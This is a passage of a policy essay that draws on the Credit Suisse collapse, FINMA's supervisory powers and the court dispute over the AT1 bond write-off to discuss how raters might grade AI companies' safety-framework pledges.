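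The authorities had not broken a promise, because FINMA had always described resolution as a last resort. But their choice suggests that people may prefer a milder option when a trigger occurs, even if the drastic response is ready. OpenAI's partial pause of work on Astra is similar. A rater should therefore decide in advance which substitutes would count as keeping a pledge, and record separately whether the substitute contained the danger.

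### Bonds whose trigger went to court

Credit Suisse had issued two kinds of debt designed to absorb losses in a crisis. Bail-in bonds would have become shares in a restructuring, but FINMA did not order one. Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds would lose their value if a "viability event" defined in the contract occurred. The bank wrote off all its AT1 bonds, about 16.5 billion francs in nominal value, on FINMA's order.

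Whether the write-off of the AT1 bonds followed their terms is still in dispute. FINMA and UBS argued that the contract's conditions had been met, but the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in October 2025 that they had not (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements, and the court found that the state support had only provided liquidity. The government had amended an emergency ordinance on the day of the write-off to authorize FINMA's order, but the court held that this was not a sufficient legal basis.

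FINMA and UBS appealed. Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* reports that the Federal Supreme Court has suspended the ruling's effect, so the bonds remain worthless for now. In October 2026, Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses* listed the case among UBS's continuing disputes.

More than three years after the write-off, the parties still disagree about whether a trigger in a legal contract occurred, with billions of francs at stake. A court may never rule on whether an AI company's trigger occurred, so a scorecard may have to mark it "disputed" for years.

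### Powers that a scorecard does not have

FINMA could inspect Credit Suisse and give it orders. Between 2018 and 2022 it reviewed the bank on site 108 times and recorded 382 points on which the bank had to act. It made the bank prepare documents for a possible buyer, and without them UBS could hardly have examined the business in the few days available. It could also have imposed the restructuring without the managers' consent. An AI rater mostly sees what companies choose to publish, and the new laws on AI frameworks give even state officials much weaker powers than FINMA had.

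A supervisor with this much access approved a recovery plan that then fell short, so a rater who relies on published documents should be even more cautious about treating a good plan as a prediction of what a company will do. But Credit Suisse is not evidence that AI companies will abandon their pledges. The bank was losing money and depositors, whereas an AI company may reach a dangerous threshold when business is going well. It could then better afford a pause, but would also have more to gain by continuing.

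FINMA has since said that it will look more closely at whether banks can carry out their recovery measures in time, and that resolution planning will include regular crisis exercises with other authorities. It also suspended its annual approval of UBS's recovery and emergency plans because the takeover required UBS to revise them, according to FX News Group's *UBS’s recovery and emergency plans to be revised*. Similarly, when an AI company announces that it will rewrite its safety framework, a rater could suspend the grade for the affected pledges until the new text is published.
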